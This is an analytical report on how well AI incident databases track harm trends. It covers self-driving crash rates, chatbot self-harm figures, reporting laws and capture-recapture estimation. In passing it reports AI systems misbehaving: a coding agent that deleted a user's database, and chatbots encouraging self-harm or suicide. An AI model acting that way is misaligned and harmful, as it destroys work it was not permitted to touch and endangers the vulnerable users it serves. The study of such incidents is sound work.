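| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Total harm can rise even when the trend is labelled "mitigating". If exposure triples and the rate of harm halves, total harm rises by 50%.

A revised version of the study also gives each trajectory a probability. The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to every estimate. A factor of 1.5 on 100 million miles, for example, means a 95% range of 67 million to 150 million. A computer then draws many values from these ranges and classifies each draw.

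To avoid false confidence, the method measures confidence in a trend as the difference between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. If exposure rises in 90% of draws and falls in 10%, the confidence is 0.8. If harm per unit of exposure falls in 80% and rises in 20%, it is 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.48, so the method assigns 48% of the probability to the four trajectories combined and 52% to "unclassifiable".

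None of this corrects for a change in reporting. A database that captures only 1% of incidents can still show the trend correctly if that share stays about the same every year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the share often shifts, for instance when a story goes viral. The fivefold rise in incidents found on X could therefore reflect a change in reporting.

### Self-driving cars: more crashes, fewer per mile

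Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. For self-driving cars, the rule applies if the automated system was engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports for harm and estimated the mileage themselves:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
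| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with a probability of 91%.

The mileage is the weaker half of the calculation. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the regulator declined to add mileage to its reporting requirements, saying they exist to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. Other official mileage figures are partial. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives just over 9 million miles for the year to November 2025, but only for vehicles with testing permits. California also has data on paid driverless taxi rides, which Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025) converts into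 passenger-miles. That measure counts a mile with three passengers three times and leaves out miles driven empty between pickups.

So the researchers used the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's running totals, which were 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between these totals gives about 57 million miles for 2024.

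For 2025 they started from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, whose announcements imply a total of about 170 million miles by December. They divided this by Waymo's share of the industry, which they took as the average of two estimates, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a strange choice for calculating a crash rate, because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the 49% share, and about 7.5 using only the 68% share.

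A newer mileage total allows a rough check. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* cites a report that put total American self-driving mileage at 360 million miles, a figure published by May 2026. If the total rose at a constant rate from the May 2025 figure, self-driving cars drove about 157 million miles in 2025 and had 6.5 crashes per million miles. On this estimate, the crash rate still fell, but by about 31% instead of 42%.

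Exposure is easy to get wrong. An April 2026 draft of the study, for example, treated the 145 million miles as a single year's driving, although the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association presents the figure as a running total. With that mileage and slightly different crash counts, the rate fell by only 7%.

### A change in the crash rules

The crash count also has a problem, because on 16 June 2025 NHTSA narrowed what companies must report. If nobody is hurt and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, a self-driving car's crash now generally counts only if no other vehicle was involved or the self-driving car hit the other vehicle. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver bumps into a stationary car. It also largely stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

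Both changes would lower the 2025 count even if the cars drove as before. Based on 157 million miles, the new rules would account for the entire fall in the rate if they removed 31% of the year's reports. Since they applied for only the last six and a half months, they would need to have removed about half of the reports from that period. That is a lot, but minor contacts are common. According to Waymo, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

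The crash rate probably fell, but the 91% figure looks too high. The simulation allowed each crash count an error of only about 10% either way, which leaves little room for the effect of a change in the reporting rules. Counting only crashes with injuries would be a better test, because companies had to report those throughout. According to the April draft, crashes with property damage alone accounted for most of the increase.

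Crash reports tend to be more complete for self-driving cars, which have many sensors and usually belong to the company that files the report. Driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human at the wheel, are mostly in private cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash in one of these cars unless the owner contacts it. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, complaints and news stories, but Consumer Reports (2025) argued that the amended order did little about companies that underreport.

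A falling crash rate also doesn't show whether the cars make roads safer, because that depends on how often people would have crashed on the same trips. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. The human figure is adjusted for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that even long-established police records miss 32% of injury crashes.

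### How many of these crashes reach the AIID?

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA whether or not a journalist notices, so the NHTSA data can be used to estimate what share of incidents a database captures, which is rarely possible. For the April draft, a language model searched the AIID for self-driving car incidents in the United States that caused injury or damage. It found four matching entries each for 2024 and 2025.

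| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to NHTSA | 537 | 1,021 |
| Matching AIID entries | 4 | 4 |
| Entries as a share of crashes | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Lowest estimate of incidents in those entries | 15 | 37 |
| Incidents as a share of crashes | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The AIID therefore seems to capture between 0.4% and 4% of reportable crashes. The press's sensitivity must be higher, because contributors submit only some of what newspapers print, but these data can't show by how much. Sensitivity to serious crashes is surely higher too, because newspapers have little reason to cover minor ones.

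The number of crashes nearly doubled between the two years, while the rate per mile probably fell. Someone who looked only at AIID entries would have seen no change.

The share of crashes with an AIID entry roughly halved, but this is weak evidence that journalists are losing interest in routine robotaxi accidents. With four entries a year, a drop this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The drop also disappears when the comparison uses incidents instead of entries, and contributors may still add crashes from 2025. A fair test of whether familiar failures lose their news value would require searching newspapers directly.

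### Chatbots and self-harm: one question, two answers

There is no equivalent of the crash reports for chatbots and self-harm. A language model estimated that the AIID's twelve matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 people in total.

That range is so wide because a few entries describe whole populations of users, while others describe one person. The final digits suggest that individual cases contributed a couple of dozen people at most and that round estimates for a few general entries supplied the rest. The total therefore depends almost entirely on whether somebody wrote an article about the problem in general that year.

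OpenAI, one such general source, estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is more than 1.2 million people a week, at least 11 times the AIID's highest estimate for the whole year. OpenAI's figure is evidence about exposure, because it covers users worldwide who raise the subject, including those who get a good reply, whereas the AIID's figure is an estimate of people harmed.

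Mengesha and colleagues reached opposite conclusions depending on which figures they used:

| | April 2026 draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as exposure | People who use chatbots for emotional support | Conversations about suicide or self-harm |
| Main source for exposure | Survey of ChatGPT use for learning and entertainment | OpenAI's figures on its users |
| Exposure, 2024 to 2025 | 64 million to 88 million | 4 million to 12 million |
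| Matches in AIM, the OECD's monitor | 8 to 55 | 8 to 77 |
| Result | Escalating | Mitigating, with 59% probability |

The draft's answer was poorly founded. Using ChatGPT to learn or for fun is a weak proxy for seeking emotional support. The model's estimate of the number of people harmed in AIM's entries also rose from between 9 and 17 in 2024 to between 100,000 and a million in 2025. A real increase that large would have been noticed by other means. The jump is again presumably due to some of the later entries describing whole populations.

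The revised answer is better but depends heavily on OpenAI's data. If the share of conversations that went badly in 2025 were above the 60% estimated for 2024, rather than a third, the trajectory would be escalating. OpenAI also decides what counts as a sign of suicidal planning, and other chatbots may attract different users or respond differently. The study allows for much of this doubt by giving a sizeable probability to "unclassifiable".

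The database search itself seems less of a problem. In judging whether an entry matched, the language model agreed with human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.81 against 0.68). But only four people took part, and one pair of ratings agreed so perfectly that the researchers suspected a leak.

### When the right answer is to abstain

The revised study could not classify three other questions, all about harms that incident databases often record.

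The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, while the AIID had 21 entries on investment scams that used deepfakes. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, so the true number of victims may be some 20 times the number of complaints. Harm probably rose, but it is impossible to say whether the scams were becoming more effective or just more common, because nobody knows how many people saw a fraudulent video and ignored it.

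Wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition match did not meet the range rule. Campaigners had documented only ten cases through 2024, a few a year. The closest figure to an upper limit was the total of about 60,000 searches that seven federal agencies ran over several years, but state and local police, who run most searches, publish no comparable total.

For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, the available data showed opposite trends. In Verizon's annual reports, data breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall reflects changes in which organisations contributed data. They treat declining to draw a conclusion as a finding, and warn that officials could use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

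### Who has to report AI incidents

Mandatory reports could eventually provide reference standards for more types of harm. The table compares the few reporting duties specific to AI with NHTSA's crash order, which is a road-safety measure and the only one in the table that produces a detailed public record.

| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or as little as 2 for the gravest | No duty to publish |
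| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Individual reports confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
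| NHTSA crash order | 106 named companies | Certain crashes | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | Yes, with some details removed |

An EU regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes. The delay is 16 months, until December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 12 months, until August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk obligations, so it is less clear whether its reporting duty was also postponed. The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, including Article 55.

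Under the two articles, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the two sets of reports. They also consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow, because it excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

California's law covers even rarer events. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A chatbot encouraging one user's suicide would probably not qualify. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, CalMatters (2025) reports. Legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency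 Services will produce a report on the incidents reported to it, which could provide a count but not the exposure data needed to interpret it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that this deadline also applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. New York should therefore receive more mistaken reports, but receive the correct ones sooner. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers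 may be able to report to a federal body instead if the state regulator considers the federal rules equivalent.

### Why regional gaps are harder to check

All these reporting duties apply in places with widespread internet access and many journalists. If the reports ever become public, they will add most to the record for the places it already covers best, and the gap between the United States and Africa could appear to widen even if the number of incidents stays the same.

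The laws could occasionally cover harm elsewhere, since the companies that must report sell their models worldwide. But they would rarely apply to the incidents most often recorded in Africa. For example, a deepfake of a Nigerian doctor selling a false cure is not a catastrophic risk or a loss of control over a model, and it doesn't obviously involve a high-risk system under the EU's rules.

That leaves little to check a gap against. Suppose an analyst asks how many Nigerians lose money to deepfake scams each year. The few entries in AIM and the AIID give a minimum for harm. Microsoft's figures on AI use are a poor measure of exposure, because victims need not use AI themselves. Unless police or banks in Nigeria hold usable fraud records, the framework's rules would require the analyst to abstain from answering. The low count would then not show whether the scams are rare or go unreported.

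## What would reduce the gaps in AI incident records?

Paying people to read local news and fact-checking sites would probably do the most to fill the gaps, especially if local organisations also sent in cases that never reach the press. The evidence is mainly a small health study and one AIID editor's searches, because nobody seems to have published a pilot designed for AI incidents. A statistical method called capture-recapture can estimate how many events are missing from both of two lists, but today's AI incident databases share too many sources for it to give a reliable total.

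### Estimating what two lists both missed

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of cases, treating a case that appears on both lists like a marked fish caught again.

Suppose N events happened. The first list has n₁ of them, the second has n₂, and m events are on both. If being on the first list doesn't affect an event's chance of being on the second, then the second list should contain the same share of the first list's events as of all events:

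**m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

The newspaper study by Schwind and colleagues has suitable pairs of lists, one from local readers and one from HealthMap. In Bangladesh, HealthMap listed 7 of the readers' 28 events, or a quarter. If HealthMap's 27 events were also a quarter of all events, there were 108 in total.

| | Bangladesh | Bolivia | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' events (n₁) | 28 | 24 | 29 |
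| HealthMap's events (n₂) | 27 | 106 | 7 |
| Events on both lists (m) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Events on at least one list | 48 | 121 | 36 |
| Estimated total (N) | 108 | 283 | none |

About 60 events in Bangladesh were therefore missing from both lists. That figure is very rough because it depends on only seven matches. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to about 100 events, with a 95% interval from roughly 50 to 150.

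The definition of an event also matters, because the readers counted "risk events" that HealthMap wasn't designed to collect. If all the matches were actual disease, leaving out the risk events lowers the estimate to about 85 in Bangladesh and 141 in Bolivia. Repeated reports in HealthMap's total would also make the Bolivian figure too high.

Cameroon has no estimate because the two lists had no events in common, so the formula would divide by zero. One match would have given an estimate of 203 events, and two matches about 102. Only four of the readers' 29 events were disease events, and counting only those, one match would have given an estimate of 28. The lack of matches could easily be due to chance. Random lists of four and seven events would have none in common about three times in four if Cameroon had 100 disease events, and about three times in ten if it had only 28.

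The avian influenza study described earlier allows a better test, because countries report these outbreaks officially. It counted 230 events found by PADI-web and 68 by HealthMap, with 37 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 423. The official total was 351, and up to 39 events without an official match may also have been real, so the estimate was between 8% and 21% too high. That is quite good for two tools that relied on English-language news. But veterinary authorities test for this disease and announce the results, so nearly every confirmed outbreak had some chance of reaching the press, whereas many AI incidents have no chance of doing so.

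### Why the method struggles with AI databases

Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 200. Each database independently picks up 100 of those 200, and they share 50. The formula then estimates the total as 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200, which is the number of incidents in the press and leaves out the other 800.

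In practice, the estimate would probably be lower still, because both databases are more likely to include the biggest stories. If they shared 70 incidents instead of 50, the estimate would fall to 143. The databases also copy from each other. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC, the third public collection, had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents as of May 2024.

The press and X are less alike, but they influence each other. Jason Lemkin's posts about his deleted database led to news stories, so one account could put the incident on both lists. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of total incidents too low. Specialised sources create the opposite problem. If the press covered only deepfakes and X users posted only about coding agents, the lists would have no incidents in common, even if each was complete for its own subject. An analyst would need to make a separate estimate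 for each type of harm, and would then often have very few matches.

Matching incidents across databases is also difficult. The AIID and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common when Agarwal and Nene compared them: an ID, title, description, date, developer and deployer. To combine these collections with AIM, Allmendinger and colleagues first linked records that shared a web address or an AIID number. They then used software to group similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because losing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate.

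That is a sensible rule for building a database, but it makes capture-recapture estimates too high. In the invented example, missing ten of the 50 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 250. Better software for linking new reports to existing AIID incidents may help. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats this linking as an automated search task.

No one seems to have published how many incidents the AIID and AIM share. Allmendinger and colleagues had 6,129 incidents from AIM alone and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, but their paper does not report how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. The formula would give a total of about 27,000 incidents if a quarter of them were, but only about 11,000 if three-quarters were. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the same three collections without removing duplicates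 between them.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued failures by AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and were not sampled at random.

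Three or more lists would help, because statisticians can then allow for some of the copying between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems and notes which of them recorded each fatal incident. It estimates how many incidents are missing and how many people died in them, separately for groups such as time periods or regions. The same approach could work for one type of AI harm in one country, ideally with a list that doesn't depend on journalists, such as fraud complaints to banks.

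*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of what AI agents did, but all its data are synthetic.

### Paying people to read local news

The newspaper study is also the best evidence on what local collection would cost. In Tanzania, the newspapers themselves cost very little, so the main expense was probably reading time, which varied by country:

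| | Bangladesh | Bolivia | Cameroon | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per week (minutes) | 271 | 53 | 137 | 66 | 60 |
| Events not in HealthMap | 21 | 15 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| Hours of reading per such event | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | – |

Across the five countries, readers spent about 2.2 hours for each event HealthMap lacked. The figure could be twice that, because the study had ten readers and seems to give the average time per reader. Either way, the work takes little time per event. Four of the five country coordinators said they would probably continue some form of it, although they had trouble finding people who could read local languages and write summaries in English.

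Local newspapers probably report AI incidents less often than disease. If they reported them a tenth as often, each incident would take between 20 and 45 hours to find, which is still practical for a few countries. Reading fact-checkers' websites should be quicker, since much of what they publish already concerns fake images and videos. Atherton's searches in southeastern Europe come closest to testing this for AI. They show that unrecorded incidents can be found, but he hasn't published how many hours he spent.

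Which sources a team reads matters more than how many hours it spends reading them. The Ugandan team excluded many national newspapers and found nothing. A team that read only fact-checkers would find many deepfakes but few cases of people wrongly refused loans.

### Translation, radio and reports from the public

Language models make translation cheap, and some AIID contributors already use them. AIM also includes articles in other languages, such as a Greek article about Meta's advertising system. Translation would help most where newspapers are online but in languages the database's staff cannot read. Language was probably not the problem in Cameroon, so translation would have helped little there.

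Accuracy is the main concern. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract what companies and others did after each incident. Another model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and rated 87% as faithful. Most errors left out a qualification or who made the claim, and errors were concentrated in non-English articles. Such an error can turn "the family says a chatbot encouraged him" into "a chatbot encouraged him", which matters in a database that contains many allegations.

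Allmendinger and colleagues required their model to copy a sentence from the source to support each label, and a label without one did not count. A database could use a similar safeguard by keeping the original sentence next to its translation, so that a speaker of the language can check the translation.

Radio and television are harder to cover, and the newspaper study left them out for lack of transcripts. Speech-recognition software has since made transcription much cheaper, though it may work poorly in languages with little training data. Nobody appears to have tested it for detecting AI incidents, so a trial with one or two stations would be more sensible than a large programme.

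Local organisations can already submit cases to the AIID through an open web form, but this has not been enough. As of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the database's incidents, and its most frequent sources were American and British publications. Submitting is voluntary and brings no reward. AIM did not take submissions from the public when the OECD described its methods, but the OECD was developing a way to accept them. It also planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in cases that newspapers missed.

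Iradukunda proposes that researchers, journalists and civil society organisations in Africa document incidents and submit them to the AIID. Governments would monitor incidents nationally and share what they learn, and funders would support the people best placed to notice harm. She also proposes sharing information across borders through an international network of AI measurement bodies and agreements with national AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. One of her reasons is that many AI models used in Africa are used worldwide, so a failure there can be an early warning for other regions.

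Her proposals are reasonable, but she reports no pilot and gives no costs. As a small first step, a fact-checking organisation in Nigeria or Kenya could pay one person for six months to submit every AI case its staff come across and record the hours this takes.

People who have been harmed could also report directly. One model is NASA's long-running voluntary reporting system for aviation, which combines multiple reports of the same event. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns against using these reports to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, near-miss reporting and voluntary channels as design choices for AI. Direct reporting would help most with scams and harmful chatbot conversations, where victims usually know that something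 went wrong. It would help very little when applicants don't know that software rejected them.

Companies often know more about incidents than their users do. But according to the AI Incident Database, many keep user complaints and bug reports instead of detailed internal records of harm, because those records could become evidence in a lawsuit. The complaints and bug reports would be a valuable second list for capture-recapture, since a complaint can reach a company without any press coverage. Existing legal reporting duties are too narrow to make most of them public.

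### How a combined system could work

Suppose someone uses a deepfake of a Nigerian doctor to sell a false cure on Facebook, and a pharmacist in Ibadan complains about it in a public post in Yoruba.

**1. A post becomes a lead.** Software searches public posts in Yoruba as well as English, and local organisations forward complaints from private WhatsApp groups if the sender agrees. The database records the pharmacist's post as a lead, not yet as an incident. This step misses posts that don't contain the search terms, as well as people who are offline, afraid to complain or unaware that AI was involved.

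**2. A person verifies it.** Someone who reads Yoruba finds the video, asks the doctor whether he made it and looks for the original footage. ECDC's rule that unofficial posts need an official source would be too strict here, because no authority confirms most AI incidents. A link to a shared chat, a court filing or an admission by the company could also count as evidence. Verification would still exclude some real incidents, such as a scam whose victim deleted the messages out of embarrassment.

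**3. Press and official records add detail.** A fact-checker may identify the software, and police complaints may show how many people lost money. Staff attach these sources to the existing record instead of opening a new one. An article that only repeats the pharmacist's post adds no confirmation, so staff need to trace where each article got its information. Records of obscure incidents will still have little detail, which can make the incidents look less serious than they were.

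**4. The record keeps its sources and a confidence level.** Kumar and colleagues' registry is a good model. Each of its 487 records must have a working link and a supporting quotation. They rated 457 records as high confidence and 30 as medium, which they allowed when the original source was unavailable. They kept another 52 leads separate and left them out of all statistics because they couldn't retrieve a source for them.

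A high rating in that registry means a source supports the record, not that the researchers confirmed the event themselves. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, which made them more likely to miss the first person's mistakes. In a combined system, it would be better for the second person to rate a sample without seeing those labels.

The record should also show which sources found the incident independently. Databases usually discard this information when they merge duplicates, but capture-recapture requires it. Kumar and colleagues kept it by saving every candidate and each decision to merge.

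### False reports, exposed complainants and distorted trends

Wider collection will bring in more false reports. Only 3% of Epitweetr's alerts led to a verified event, which suggests that most automated leads would be worthless. Staff can dismiss many of them in seconds, but a convincing fake takes much longer to check. Keeping unverified leads out of the totals prevents most of the damage to the statistics. It also protects capture-recapture estimates, which false reports inflate because they rarely have a match on another list. In the earlier example with two lists of 100, adding 50 false reports to one list would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

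The risk to people who complain is more serious, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. A worker who reports an employer's monitoring software could lose her job, and someone who reports a police facial recognition system may risk worse. Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the names of private individuals in their dataset with a placeholder, kept only short quotations and offered to remove records on request. In a small town, the employer and the date may still identify someone.

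A database can publish the region and month instead of the exact place and day, and keep contact details in a separate file that few people can open. This makes records harder to match, so staff should match them before removing the details. Iradukunda's proposal that governments run national monitoring makes sense for scams and chatbot failures, but she also lists more repressive authoritarianism among the risks AI brings to Africa. People therefore need an independent organisation to receive complaints about the state's own use of AI.

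Better collection also changes the trend a database shows. If a new team of local readers tripled the share of incidents captured, the count would triple without any change in harm. Searching older news also changes the counts for past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that AIID counts for earlier years are still being updated, so a chart downloaded today may not match one from last year.

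The mix of sources can affect other results as much as it affects the total. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that share to 40%.

None of this justifies leaving a region unmonitored, since the trend there is already unreliable. A database can publish one count of all known incidents and another of only those found through a fixed set of sources and search methods. The second count is better for trends, although it will still drift if those sources change what they cover. When a new team starts work, staff should label the incidents it finds and continue the old searches for at least a year, so that anyone can see how much of the rise came from the extra searching.
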